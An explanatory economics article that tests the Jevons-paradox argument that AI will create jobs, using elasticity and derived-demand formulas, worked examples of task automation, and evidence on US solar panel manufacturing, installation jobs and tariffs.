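# Cheap goods and complementary work: past technologies as a guide to AI and jobs

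## What the argument from past technologies claims

When a technology makes something much cheaper, people usually buy more of it, and the work that goes with it can grow. Cheap solar panels, for example, created jobs for people who install them on roofs. Many economists and commentators expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do the same for human work in general. They expect that as software such as ChatGPT makes drafting, coding and analysis cheap, customers will ask for more of what lawyers and programmers produce, and employers will need more people. The argument is usually called the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who applied it to coal.

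### Coal and steam engines

Jevons's *The Coal Question* (1865) was about Britain's supply of cheap fuel. In the preface to the second edition, Jevons described its subject as the "exhaustion of our coal mines". By this he meant deeper mines and more expensive coal, since he thought nobody would ever reach the bottom of the seams. Missemer (2012) remarks that people now know the book almost entirely for one point, about efficiency.

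Many of Jevons's contemporaries hoped that better engines and furnaces would solve the problem by doing the same work with less coal. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas" and used blast furnaces to explain why. The coal that an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the coal burned in each. If furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and customers buy more. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that total coal use rises, even though each furnace burns less. If this did not happen within one industry, Jevons expected that industry's progress to stimulate others, which would burn the coal instead. The term "Jevons effect" refers to this rise in the total use of a resource when people use it more efficiently.

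Jevons's best figures came from Scotland. Ironmakers there had cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third of the old amount, yet their total coal use had risen tenfold, so they must have been making more than thirty times as much iron. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the new demand came from the lower price of iron and how much from other causes, such as the railway building of the same decades. Jevons limited his argument to industry, where saving fuel lowers the price of something for sale. He excluded household coal, about a third of the total, because people could burn less at home with some loss of comfort, and most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations.

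Jevons mentioned jobs in the chapter only as an analogy. Before turning to coal, he reminded readers that new machinery throws labourers out of work for a time, but that the cheaper products then sell so well that more people end up employed than before. His example was seamstresses with sewing machines, and he gave no figures for them. The idea was already familiar. Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, had set it out more cautiously in 1832, in a passage that HackerNoon reprints. He thought the extra demand would absorb a considerable part of the displaced labour, and perhaps, in some cases, all of it. Jevons took the effect on labour as known and used it to argue about coal, whereas commentators on AI start from his conclusion about coal and use it to argue about labour.

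### From coal to workers

Economists mostly forgot the coal argument until the oil crisis of the 1970s. According to Michigan Public (2025), they then revived it as the "rebound effect" to ask how much fuel more efficient cars would save. Writers later applied it to water and refrigeration. Its latest use, according to The Common Reader's *The Economic Paradox That (We Hope!) Might Save Us All* (2025), is as a reason not to worry about office jobs.

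In April 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, named that use the "Jevons employment effect". In a short note for Apollo, *The Jevons Employment Effect From AI* (2026), Slok argues that AI lowers the cost of some tasks done by lawyers, accountants and consultants, that cheaper services attract more buyers, and that the number of firms and workers in the field grows as a result. The evidence is thin. The chart of the growing market is a drawing, which Slok labels an illustration. The other two charts use official US data on youth unemployment and new businesses, and Slok thinks it likely that youth unemployment fell because graduates were founding start-ups. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, an article for Fortune, replied that young people starting companies is different from law firms hiring more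 associates. Angelo also asked whether clients have a large unmet demand for legal memos and financial models, or already buy about as many as they want.

A month before Slok's note, the journalist Annie Lowrey (2026) asked in her Atlantic article *How to Guess If Your Job Will Exist in Five Years* whether a worker is more like coal or a horse. Better steam engines made coal more useful, and Britain burned more of it. Tractors and trucks did the farm horse's work better, and farmers got rid of nearly all their horses. Lowrey thought programmers looked like coal, since businesses employed 6 per cent more software engineers than a year earlier. She thought the same of radiologists, because better imaging had created more scans to interpret. The radiologist example is less clear-cut, since Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) attributes the shortage of radiologists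 partly to an ageing population.

Lowrey did not think that everyone would fare the same way, and the comparisons with horses and coal are both open to doubt. The economist John Horton argues that horses fared so badly because they could do only one thing, exert force, whereas most low-skilled jobs now call for a mixture of abilities. He adds that being able to do only one thing is more typical of highly skilled workers. *Are Humans 21st Century's Coal?* (Karlinsky, 2024) points out that developed countries have since replaced most of their coal with oil, gas, nuclear power and renewables. Someone in the 19th century who inferred from the Jevons effect that coal was safe would have been right for only a few decades.

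The economist Brad DeLong, in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, answered Lowrey in much this spirit two days after the article came out. DeLong treats the Jevons effect as a tendency that appears only when demand responds strongly to price, regulation does not get in the way, and the technology opens up valuable new uses. It also cannot continue forever, because people who spent a growing share of their income on one thing as it got cheaper would eventually spend everything on it. In the short to medium run, DeLong argues, occupations that can use AI as an aid, such as software engineering and some kinds of medicine and design, look like coal. Over longer periods, any given bundle of tasks may be displaced as horses were, as buyers' basic needs are met and machines that can do the tasks mature. This has already happened to farming and much clerical work, and DeLong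 sees "no reason knowledge work is magically exempt".

### The terms economists use

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly demand responds to price. It is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. *Philosophy Mondays*, a series of blog posts, gives a made-up example in which cars become 10 per cent more efficient and people respond by driving 25 per cent more miles. If that means 10 per cent less fuel per mile, and the price of fuel hasn't changed, a mile has become 10 per cent cheaper and the elasticity is about 2.5. Total fuel use rises by 12.5 per cent, since 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125. If people had driven only 5 per cent more, the elasticity would have been 0.5 and fuel use would have fallen. Economists call demand elastic when the elasticity is above one, in which case total spending on the good rises as its price falls.

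Two inputs are complements if demand for one rises when the other becomes cheaper, and substitutes if it falls. If tiles get cheap, more people redo their bathrooms and tilers get more work, but a restaurant that can buy a cheap dishwasher hires fewer people to wash up. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, apply the distinction to technology and skilled work, contrasting the anaesthetist, who needs monitoring equipment to do the job, with the interpreter at a public event, whom translation software can replace. The same machine can be both a substitute for labour and a complement to it. Karlinsky gives the example of the tractor, which does the work of dozens of farmers and still needs one to drive it.

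Derived demand is demand for an input that comes from demand for the product it helps to make. Bakeries hire bakers, for example, because people want bread. The English economist John A. Hobson pointed out in 1893 that, for a given output and at equal wages, a new machine must reduce the total labour needed, even counting the people who build and maintain it, because otherwise it would save nothing. A labour-saving machine can therefore raise employment in the trade that adopts it only through derived demand, by leading the trade to sell more.

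### Two claims about jobs

Public debate often treats two claims as one, though they need different evidence. In the direct case, a technology makes the workers in an occupation more productive, and the question is whether the occupation grows or shrinks. Newport, a writer on technology and work, gives the example of a programmer who can now do the work of five. Companies might dismiss four out of five programmers, or software might become so cheap that many more people and organisations pay for their own. Customers would have to buy five times as much software to keep the same number of programmers busy, and even more for the occupation to grow.

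In the complement case, a technology makes one input cheaper, which affects demand for the work used with it. For example, cheaper solar panels make more people want them, and if each roof takes as many hours to fit as before, even a modest rise in sales means more work for installers. Demand needs to grow much less than it would if the technology made the installers themselves faster. The risks are also different. Panels may be such a small part of the bill that buyers hardly notice the saving, or someone may find a way to automate the installation.

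Coal in a more efficient engine is an example of the direct case, because people use coal more efficiently and the question is how much coal they use in total. Slok also starts with the direct case, using lawyers and accountants whose own tasks get cheaper, but then concludes that "cheaper inputs don't shrink industries". That conclusion is closer to the complement case, and it leaves open how many people an industry employs. Lowrey's programmers fit both cases. Some write code faster with AI, which is the direct case. Others have jobs because executives want people to work out how to use AI products, so AI is the cheap input and their work is the complement.

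The same thing can happen inside a single job. If AI drafts a lawyer's contracts and the lawyer still negotiates them, drafting and negotiating are complements, while for the legal profession as a whole the case is direct. So it matters whether a forecast is about a task, an occupation or an industry. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on AI that evaluates work in organisations, similarly lists the boundaries of the activity being measured among the factors that any rebound depends on.

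### What has to be true of AI

*The Jevons Misunderstanding*, a newsletter essay critical of the argument, gives the popular version in three steps: efficiency expands demand, cheaper work creates more work, and therefore workers will be fine. A version that could support the conclusion needs five premises.

1. The price falls. AI has to lower what customers pay as well as what the work costs the firm. A law firm that drafts a contract in half the time and charges the old fee will not sell more contracts because of it. In Babbage's account competition did this job: rivals bought the same machine and undersold one another until profits were back at their usual rate.

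2. Demand responds strongly enough. For lawyers there is plainly unmet need. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, cites an estimate that low-income Americans get inadequate help or none with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems. Need is not the same as demand, though, since these clients have little money and some may take their problem straight to a chatbot. Nor is an elasticity just above one sure to be enough. In a simulated labour market in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI workers raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when elasticity was 1.5, and by only 0.7 points when it was 4. Where firms had little room to grow, they put AI in the place of people they already employed.

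3. Human work remains a necessary part of the product. Steele and Cruz make this a condition alongside price-sensitive demand. The usual ground for expecting it is that a job bundles many tasks. A radiologist finds abnormalities in a scan, and also checks them against the patient's history, judges how urgent they are and signs the report. Chicago Booth Review cites the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu for the view that AI can automate one such task without automating the job.

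4. Machines do not take over the remaining work in its turn. DeLong's distinction between the short and the long run turns largely on this. Chang expects AI to create new legal tasks, among them checking the quality of what it produces. That keeps lawyers employed only as long as AI does not become the better checker.

5. Workers share in the gain. An occupation can grow while its pay stagnates, or while the profits go to whoever owns the machines. Coal itself got nothing out of the demand for coal; the money went to mine owners and, to some extent, miners. DeLong regards this as a political question more than a technological one, and asks whether the AI economy will resemble Kodak in mid-century Rochester, with its broad middle class of engineers and skilled workers, or Apple, with a few billionaires in Cupertino and insecure gig work elsewhere.

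## When a cheaper input raises demand for labour

If an industry's only input is labour, a productivity gain creates jobs when the price elasticity of demand is above one. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out this case for cloth. If weavers produce one per cent more per hour at the same wage, cloth gets one per cent cheaper, and mills need more weavers only if customers buy over one per cent more. Most products also need materials, machines or other people's work, so the effect on jobs also depends on how much of the cost the technology affects and how easily producers can swap one input for another.

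The textbook version has two inputs. It assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output, and enough competition to keep the product's price equal to its cost. It also takes wages as given, so that employers can hire as many people as they want at the going rate. Under these assumptions three numbers matter:

- e is the price elasticity of demand for the product.
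- S is the elasticity of substitution. If one input becomes one per cent cheaper relative to the other, and producers then use 0.5 per cent more of it for each unit of the other, S is 0.5.
- k is the cost share of the input that the technology improves or makes cheaper, written as a fraction.

### When the workers themselves get faster

Suppose bakers' wages are 40 per cent of the cost of bread, so k is 0.4, and bakers become one per cent more productive. A given amount of baking now costs one per cent less in wages, which changes the demand for baking work in two ways.

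The scale effect comes from customers. Bread gets k per cent cheaper, so they buy k × e per cent more of it. The substitution effect comes from the bakeries. Bakers' work is now cheaper relative to machinery, and bakeries shift towards it until the ratio of baking work to machinery has risen by S per cent. To turn out the same number of loaves with the new mix, they use (1 − k) × S per cent more baking work and k × S per cent less machinery. Both effects raise the amount of baking work that bakeries want, but each baker now does one per cent more of it. The number of bakers therefore changes by

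k × e + (1 − k) × S − 1 per cent.

If e is 1.5 and S is 0.5, higher sales add 0.6 per cent to employment, the change of method adds 0.3 per cent, and the productivity gain subtracts 1 per cent. Employment falls by 0.1 per cent even though demand for bread is elastic. Employment rises only if the average of e and S, weighted by k and 1 − k, exceeds one.

Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, proves the result on which this formula rests, that when wages fall by one per cent, employers want k × e + (1 − k) × S per cent more labour. Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, a handout for MIT students, calls it the "fundamental law of factor demand". A productivity gain works like a wage cut because a given amount of work costs the employer less, but it also reduces the hours needed for that work. So a labour-saving technology adds jobs only where employers' demand for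 labour is itself elastic.

The available estimates suggest that demand for labour is usually not elastic enough for a productivity gain to raise employment. In the studies Hamermesh surveyed, a one per cent wage cut raised the demand for labour by between 0.15 and 0.5 per cent when output stayed the same. These figures cover only the substitution effect, so the scale effect would have to add another 0.5 to 0.85 per cent for a one per cent productivity gain to leave employment unchanged. If wages were, say, 70 per cent of cost, the price elasticity of demand for the product would have to be between about 0.7 and 1.2. *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation* (Dowrick and Spencer, 1994) cites eight estimates for whole industries, six of them below 0.5. If these also hold output constant, they understate the full response.

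Blien, Ludewig and Rossen (2023), in *Contradictory effects of technological change across developed countries*, tested the link with demand more directly. They estimated price elasticities of demand from industry data for nine countries, including Germany, Britain and the United States, and then examined how employment in each industry responded to productivity. Demand was generally inelastic, and productivity gains moderately reduced employment.

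Demand is much more elastic for a single firm than for its industry, because a firm that adopts a new machine before its rivals can undercut them and take their customers. Dowrick and Spencer therefore expect more opposition to new technology from a trade union that covers a whole industry or craft than from one that covers a single company, whose members may gain work at the expense of workers elsewhere. When a company adopts AI and then hires more people, the hiring is weak evidence of how AI affects employment across an occupation, because some of the new jobs may have come from competitors.

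### When something the workers use gets cheaper

Now suppose that the bakers are no faster than before, but ovens get cheaper. Ovens are input A, bakers are input B, and k is the share of cost that goes to ovens. When ovens become one per cent cheaper, bread becomes k per cent cheaper, and customers buy k × e per cent more of it. That is the scale effect, and it raises demand for bakers. The substitution effect lowers it, because bakeries rely more on ovens and use k × S per cent less of the bakers' time for each loaf. Demand for bakers changes by

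k × (e − S) per cent.

With the same numbers as before, an e of 1.5, an S of 0.5 and a cost share of 40 per cent, demand for bakers rises by 0.4 per cent. The cost share affects only the size of the change, while the direction depends on whether customers respond to the price of bread more readily than bakeries can replace bakers with ovens. The same oven can therefore complement bakers while people still want much more bread and substitute for them once people have nearly all the bread they want, even if bakeries work the same way as before.

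The same condition appears in a model of industrial robots by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, which Baldwin, Haaland and Venables (2021) describe in *Jobs and technology in general equilibrium*. In the model, cheaper robots raise employment in the industries that use them if e is greater than the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers. For AI, Steele and Cruz require both elastic demand and low substitutability, which is stricter than necessary for demand for human hours to rise. In their illustration S is 0.5, so an e of 0.8 would be enough, even though demand would be inelastic.

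The illustration also shows how the human part of a job can limit the gain from better software. A firm produces ten reports with equal amounts of software and human work, and then the software becomes twice as effective. If the firm adds no human hours, output rises by only a third when S is 0.5, compared with 48 per cent when S is 5. If the firm can sell more reports, it needs more people to get more from the software.

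In the complement case, demand for labour can usually rise even if demand for the product is much less elastic than the direct case requires, because higher sales do not first have to make up for hours saved on each loaf. When S is zero, the direct case requires e to be above 1/k, which is 2.5 if wages are 40 per cent of cost and 10 if they are 10 per cent. The complement case requires only that e be above zero.

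This advantage shrinks as substitution gets easier. With a cost share of 40 per cent and an S of 0.5, demand for labour rises if e is above 1.75 in the direct case, where the workers themselves become more productive, and above 0.5 in the complement case, where they work alongside a cheaper input. When S is 1, the threshold is 1 in both cases. When S is 1.5, it is 0.25 in the direct case and 1.5 in the complement case. Working alongside the cheaper input is therefore safer only if the input is a poor substitute for the worker.

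The two formulas also show why the rule of thumb works for a technology that makes every input more productive, the kind Blien and colleagues model. Labour gets the direct effect from its own productivity gain and the complement effect from gains in the other inputs. Adding the two effects cancels S and k, leaving e − 1.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A rooftop solar system costs 3.00, with 1.00 going to panels and 2.00 to installers' labour. The whole cost of a panel is panel makers' wages. Every system needs the same number of panels and the same hours of fitting, so S is zero. The value of e is 2 at every price.

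Panel makers' productivity then doubles while their wages stay the same. The price of panels halves to 0.50, and the price of the system falls from 3.00 to 2.50. The old price was 1.2 times the new one, so sales rise to 1.2² = 1.44 times their old level. Installers have 44 per cent more systems to fit, so their number rises by the same proportion. The factories also need to make 44 per cent more panels, but each panel maker produces twice as many, so employment there falls by 28 per cent (1.44 ÷ 2 = 0.72).

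Other values of e and S reverse these results. The table assumes that both stay constant as prices change.

| e | S | New system price | Sales | Installers | Panel makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.50 | +44% | +44% | −28% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.50 | +107% | +107% | +4% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.50 | +10% | +10% | −45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.38 | +12% | −11% | −11% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.12 | +100% | −29% | +183% |

With fixed proportions, panel makers gain only if e is above about 3.8, the level at which sales double. Installers lose only when S is greater than e, so with fixed proportions they cannot lose, however weak demand is. An S of 3 would mean that extra panels can easily replace installers' time. For example, an installer might lay cheap panels flat across a whole roof instead of spending hours angling a few towards the sun. In that case installers' jobs fall by 29 per cent even though sales of systems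 double, while employment in the panel factories rises.

The formulas are exact only for small changes, because k changes as prices move. Halving the price of panels cuts their share of the cost from a third to a fifth, so halving it again has less effect. The second halving lowers the system's price from 2.50 to 2.25 and raises sales by a further 23 per cent. Even if panels were free, installation would still cost 2.00. Sales would then be 2.25 times their original level, and no further progress in panel making could raise them. Installation would be the bottleneck task, and any more growth would have to come from faster installation, which is the direct case for installers, or from something else that raises demand.

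### Marshall's plasterers

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall began the theory of derived demand by asking when a shortage of one group of workers, such as plasterers, would raise their pay a great deal. He gave four conditions: builders have no good substitute for plasterers, demand for houses is inelastic, plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house, and the other trades would accept much lower pay rather than stand idle. Because plasterers' wages were such a small part of the cost, Marshall thought even a 50 per cent rise would add too little to the price of a house to reduce demand much.

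Marshall used the example of knives, which each need one blade and one handle, so S was zero. The English economist John Hicks included substitution in a formula he published in 1932 and found that the condition about cost shares does not always hold. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, states the correction: a small share makes demand for a group of workers less elastic only if e is greater than S, because k × e + (1 − k) × S equals S + k × (e − S). If S is larger than e, a smaller k makes demand for the workers more elastic, because builders have more of the other inputs to switch to.

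The same algebra gives a less familiar result for technology. When e is greater than S, a small share of total cost helps workers who want a pay rise but hurts workers who become more productive. If plasterers are 5 per cent of the cost of a house, e is 2 and proportions are fixed, a one per cent gain in their productivity makes houses only 0.05 per cent cheaper. Although demand for houses is quite elastic in this example, sales rise by only 0.1 per cent and employment of plasterers falls by 0.9 per cent.

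Chirinko and Mallick (2011) argue that Hicks was wrong to treat cost shares as independent of S, and that Marshall's rule about substitutes therefore fails in some cases. Their objection matters when comparing trades that differ in S, since those trades tend to differ in k as well. The formulas above still hold for a small change in one trade, where k is the share observed at the start.

### When pay adjusts or workers are scarce

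So far we have assumed that employers can hire as many installers as they want at the going wage. But installers may need a licence or years of training, in which case some of the extra demand raises their pay rather than the number employed.

In the extreme case, no new installers are available. Each system still takes the same number of hours to install, so sales cannot grow. Customers compete for the existing installers until a system costs 3.00 again, which leaves customers with no saving. The panels now account for only 0.50 of that price, so installers receive 2.50 instead of 2.00, a pay rise of 25 per cent. Factory workers are worse off than before, because the factories sell no more panels and need only half as many people to make them.

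If instead a one per cent pay rise attracts one per cent more installers, their pay and numbers both rise by about 15 per cent. The system then costs about 2.80, and employment of panel makers falls by about 43 per cent. A shortage of workers in a complementary trade can therefore harm the workers whose productivity rose.

Baldwin and colleagues work this out in general. Let z be the percentage by which the supply of complementary workers grows when their pay rises by one per cent. If the other input gets one per cent cheaper, their pay changes by

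k × (e − S) ÷ (k × S + (1 − k) × e + z) per cent,

and their employment by z times as much. (The paper prints a slightly different denominator, apparently by mistake, since its own equations lead to this one.) The larger z is, the more of the gain goes into jobs. Its size doesn't affect whether the workers gain or lose, as long as it is positive.

This formula still covers only one industry. When Baldwin and colleagues model a whole economy with two sectors and two kinds of worker, z can in effect become negative, and the direction of the result can change. When workers move between sectors, the effect on their pay depends on which kinds of worker the growing and shrinking sectors mostly employ. Hamermesh notes that a single industry can expand when its costs fall, but he treats total output as fixed in an economy already at full employment. That leaves only the substitution effect, and one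 industry's growth draws workers from others.

Pay adjusts in the direct case too. If panel makers have few other places to work, some will accept lower wages, and the factories will keep more of them than the fixed-wage formula implies. Blien and colleagues allow for this by letting wages fall when unemployment rises. The effect on jobs still depends on whether demand for the product is elastic, but wage changes absorb part of it.

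Some hopes about work that AI can almost do also depend on scarcity. Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the possibility that AI automates 99 per cent of a job. The rest of the job could not be finished without the last one per cent, so pay might rise steeply, then collapse once AI could do that too. Patel offered this as speculation and added that it would apply to people who are hard to replace, such as radiologists with years of training. If many people could do the remaining one per cent, competition between them would keep pay down.

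### Pay in work that technology leaves alone

Pay can also rise in jobs that have no connection with the cheaper good, because employers there have to compete for workers with industries that have become more productive. William Baumol, an American economist, noticed this in the 1960s while asking why orchestras and theatres were short of money. Musicians needed as long as ever to perform a string quartet, but rising productivity elsewhere had raised the wages they could earn in other jobs. To keep its players, an ensemble had to pay them more and raise its prices. Economists use the term "Baumol effect" for such rises in pay and prices in work whose productivity stands still.

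Danco gives the example of air-conditioning technicians. Spending on AI creates demand for data centres, which need cooling. If technicians can earn 150 dollars an hour there, they will not repair a home air conditioner for less. Their work in data centres is a complement to AI equipment, so more equipment creates more work for them. Households pay more for repairs because of a separate effect, the Baumol effect: their demand for repairs has not changed, but technicians can earn more elsewhere.

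In the complement case, higher demand raises pay, and employment normally rises too. The Baumol effect, by contrast, raises an employer's costs, which on its own reduces sales. If barbers' pay rises by 20 per cent to keep up with other work, wages are the whole cost of a haircut and the price elasticity of demand (e) is 0.5, customers will buy about 9 per cent fewer haircuts. Danco expects people to consume more of these services anyway because society becomes richer. That can happen, depending on how incomes grow and who receives them.

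Industries with stagnant productivity can also gain workers whom more productive industries no longer need. Bessen notes that in 1967 Baumol used differences in productivity growth to explain how manufacturing's share of employment could fall relative to services. If sales of manufactured goods grow more slowly than output per worker, factories need fewer workers, and some of those who leave move into services. But the Baumol effect raises pay in those services only if workers have well-paid alternatives. If a technology mainly removed such alternatives, more people would compete for the jobs it left untouched, and pay in those jobs could fall.

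### Making a worker faster and automating a task

The formulas treat labour as a single input, but a job consists of many tasks. In lecture slides on automation, Autor (2024) distinguishes machines that take over additional tasks from machines that get better at the tasks they already do. He also distinguishes a task, which is a piece of work that produces something, from a skill, which is a worker's ability to perform a task. A worker can therefore move to other tasks when a machine takes one over.

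*Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) analyses automation as a change in how tasks are divided between people and machines. When a machine takes over a task, employers no longer need people for it, which reduces demand for labour (the displacement effect). Automation also lowers costs, which raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines also raise demand for labour (the reinstatement effect).

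An invented example shows why taking over a task differs from speeding up a worker. A consultant spends ten hours on a report, five drafting it and five checking the facts with the client. An hour of the consultant's time costs 1.00, there are initially no other costs, and the price elasticity of demand, e, is 2. In one version, a tool lets the consultant draft twice as fast. In another, software does all the drafting and costs 2.50 per report. Either way, the price of a report falls from 10.00 to 7.50, and sales rise from 100 reports to 178.

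| | Price of a report | Reports sold | Human hours per report | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.00 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Consultant drafts twice as fast | 7.50 | 178 | 7.5 | 1,333 |
| Software drafts for 2.50 | 7.50 | 178 | 5 | 889 |
| Software drafts for 4.50 | 9.50 | 111 | 5 | 554 |
| Software drafts for 1.25 | 6.25 | 256 | 5 | 1,280 |

Customers pay the same price and buy the same number of reports in the second and third rows, but human work rises by a third when the consultant drafts faster and falls by 11 per cent when software does the drafting. A faster consultant still does all the drafting, so extra sales bring extra drafting hours. When software does it, extra reports bring no human drafting work, however elastic demand is, so consultants can recover the lost hours only through checking.

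In the fourth row, automation saves little money. Software at 4.50 per report is only slightly cheaper than the consultant's five hours of drafting. It displaces as much work as better software would, but the price hardly falls, so sales grow too little to make up for the lost work, and total hours fall by 45 per cent.

The last row shows what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the deepening of automation, when machines improve at tasks they already do. If the price of software falls from 2.50 to 1.25, people lose no more drafting work, because they had none left. Human hours rise from 889 to 1,280, or 44 per cent. The solar installers' hours rose by the same percentage because in both cases an input that makes up a third of the cost halves in price, proportions are fixed and e is 2. The complement case therefore describes what happens after a machine has taken over a task. Whether the later gains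 in hours exceed the initial loss depends on how cheap the machine becomes and on whether people keep the remaining tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) find in *Modeling Automation* that, across a whole economy, automating additional tasks always reduces labour's share of national income and, for realistic parameter values, can also reduce wages. They contrast this with models in which technology makes each unit of labour or capital more productive. The same difference appears in the report example, where wages are the whole price of a report when the consultant drafts faster, but two thirds of it when software drafts for 2.50.

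Baldwin and colleagues see less of a gap between the two approaches. In the simplest task model, automation changes the weights on capital and labour in the production formula, and these weights are mathematically similar to terms for the productivity of each input. Bessen cites his own earlier research, which found that technology rarely replaced human labour completely and mostly augmented workers. This difference may come partly from whether researchers look at tasks or occupations. If software does all of a consultant's drafting, it has automated a task, but someone who looks only at the occupation will see a consultant producing more reports per hour.

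The effect on pay and employment also depends on which tasks a machine does. Steele and Cruz summarise work by Autor and Neil Thompson, who distinguish an occupation's expert tasks from its inexpert ones. Automating the expert tasks lowers pay but opens the occupation to more people, so it may gain workers. Automating the inexpert tasks raises pay and reduces employment, because fewer people can do the work that remains.

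New tasks counteract displacement. If clients begin to ask consultants for interviews that nobody offered before, human hours per report rise again. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use industry data to estimate how far new tasks have offset automation in the United States. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. They use a model to infer the changes in tasks from industry data, and do not observe individual tasks moving from people to machines.

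## Solar panels: makers and installers

Solar power is the usual example of the complement case. Panels became much cheaper, and several times as many people now install them. The evidence is also good, because an annual survey counts US solar workers and because US tariffs pushed panel prices back up for part of the period.

### How panels became cheap

Between 2010 and 2020, the inflation-adjusted US wholesale price of solar panels fell from a peak of $2.43 per watt of capacity to a low of $0.31, according to *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026). Quarterly sales ranged from 0.2 gigawatts (200 million watts) to 10.1 gigawatts.

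Most makers cut polysilicon, a purified form of silicon, into wafers, turn the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and join the cells into panels. Over the decade they got more power out of each cell, used less silicon per watt and built much larger factories. China also came to dominate production. Gerarden and colleagues estimate that making a panel there cost about two-thirds as much as in the United States.

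Cheap Chinese production can explain only part of the fall in panel prices. If every panel had come from an American factory in 2010 and from a Chinese one in 2020, that move alone would have cut the price from $2.43 to about $1.62. Most of the remaining drop to $0.31 probably came from technical progress that reached factories everywhere. Gerarden and colleagues also tested whether a country's factories get cheaper to run as its industry grows, and found no clear effect. But their test compares countries, so it would miss any savings from growth that all of them shared.

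Technical progress directly reduced the hours of work American makers needed for each panel, while the shift of production to China moved many of the remaining hours abroad.

### Where the jobs were

The National Solar Jobs Census has surveyed American employers every year since 2010. The Interstate Renewable Energy Council (IREC), a non-profit, now publishes it. The latest edition, IREC's *Solar Jobs Census*, puts total solar employment in 2024 at 280,119, and Energy Jobline (2025) gives the breakdown by type of work. The 2020 figures below come from the *National Solar Jobs Census 2020* (2021) by the Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), the industry's American trade body.

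| US jobs | 2011 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 52,500 | 154,610 | 178,713 |
| Manufacturing | 24,000 | 31,050 | 32,491 |
| Installation jobs per manufacturing job | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Installation employment more than tripled between 2011 and 2024, although the 2024 figure also includes project development, so the categories may not match exactly. Manufacturing employment rose by about a third, but that category is much broader than panel making. According to *Solar Jobs Census 2018* (2019), only 31 per cent of American solar manufacturers made panels, and 28 per cent made the structures that hold them.

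American panel output hardly changed before 2018, even though the market was growing fast. It then rose, mainly because foreign companies opened assembly plants and imported the cells. American factories still do mostly assembly. SEIA's *Solar Data Cheat Sheet* (2026) puts their annual capacity at 70 gigawatts of panels but only 3.2 gigawatts of cells.

Most of the world's solar workers are in Asia. There were 7.3 million solar jobs worldwide in 2024, 4.2 million of them in China, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in *Renewables Jobs See First Slowdown Amid Global Deployment Growth* (2026). These totals combine makers and installers.

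The extra demand in the United States seems to have created jobs more than it raised pay. SEIA found that in 2020 solar installers earned about as much as roofers, though solar electricians earned more than the average electrician. One would expect this if people can move into solar from roofing and other building trades without years of retraining.

### Tariffs as a price fall in reverse

Installation may have grown for reasons other than cheap panels. Subsidies grew alongside the industry, some states required utilities to buy renewable power, and more people wanted it for its own sake. Tariffs are a better test of the effect of price because they make panels more expensive without changing how anyone installs them. The installation work lost to a tariff therefore indicates how much work a price fall of the same size would create.

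The United States imposed four rounds of tariffs on solar products:

- In 2012 it put duties on cells from China, which many makers avoided by using cells from Taiwan.
- In 2014 it extended the duties to close that loophole.
- In February 2018 it imposed a 30 per cent tariff on cells and panels from all the main exporting countries, to fall by five percentage points a year.
- It then added tariffs of up to 25 per cent on a wide range of Chinese goods, including solar panels.

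Chinese companies responded by moving some production abroad, mostly to Southeast Asia. They made 5 per cent of their panels outside China in 2012 and 20 per cent by 2019. Panel prices in the United States still rose relative to those in nine other regions, by roughly 10 per cent after the 2014 tariffs and 20 per cent after the 2018 tariffs. Because only one country imposed the tariffs, Gerarden and colleagues treat the margins of error on these comparisons as suggestive.

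To work out what would have happened without tariffs, the researchers first estimated how strongly American buyers respond to the price of panels. Their data cover 32 manufacturers over 43 quarters, from the start of 2010 to September 2020. Simply comparing prices and sales could mislead, because a surge in demand can push up the price. They therefore looked for price changes that came from the cost of making panels, using outside influences that economists call instruments. One set of estimates uses the world prices of silver, used in cells, and aluminium, used in cells and frames. American solar panels account for only about one per cent of world silver demand, so American buyers have little influence on its price. Another set uses the price of panels in other countries.

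Gerarden and colleagues' preferred estimate of the elasticity of demand for panels is 1.44, based on metal prices. Using foreign panel prices instead, they got 1.34. When they estimated demand from solar farms and from smaller systems separately and combined the two, they got between 1.04 and 1.45, depending on how they weighted the years. All these estimates are above one, so demand for panels is elastic.

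The main weakness is that the estimates rely on a long trend in which panels got cheaper and sales grew, so anything else that steadily raised demand would look like an effect of price. When Gerarden and colleagues allow for differences between years, the elasticity rises to 1.55 using foreign prices and 3.28 using metal prices. But the margins of error become so wide that the first figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and metal prices then predict panel prices only weakly. The evidence for elastic demand is therefore reasonable but far from conclusive.

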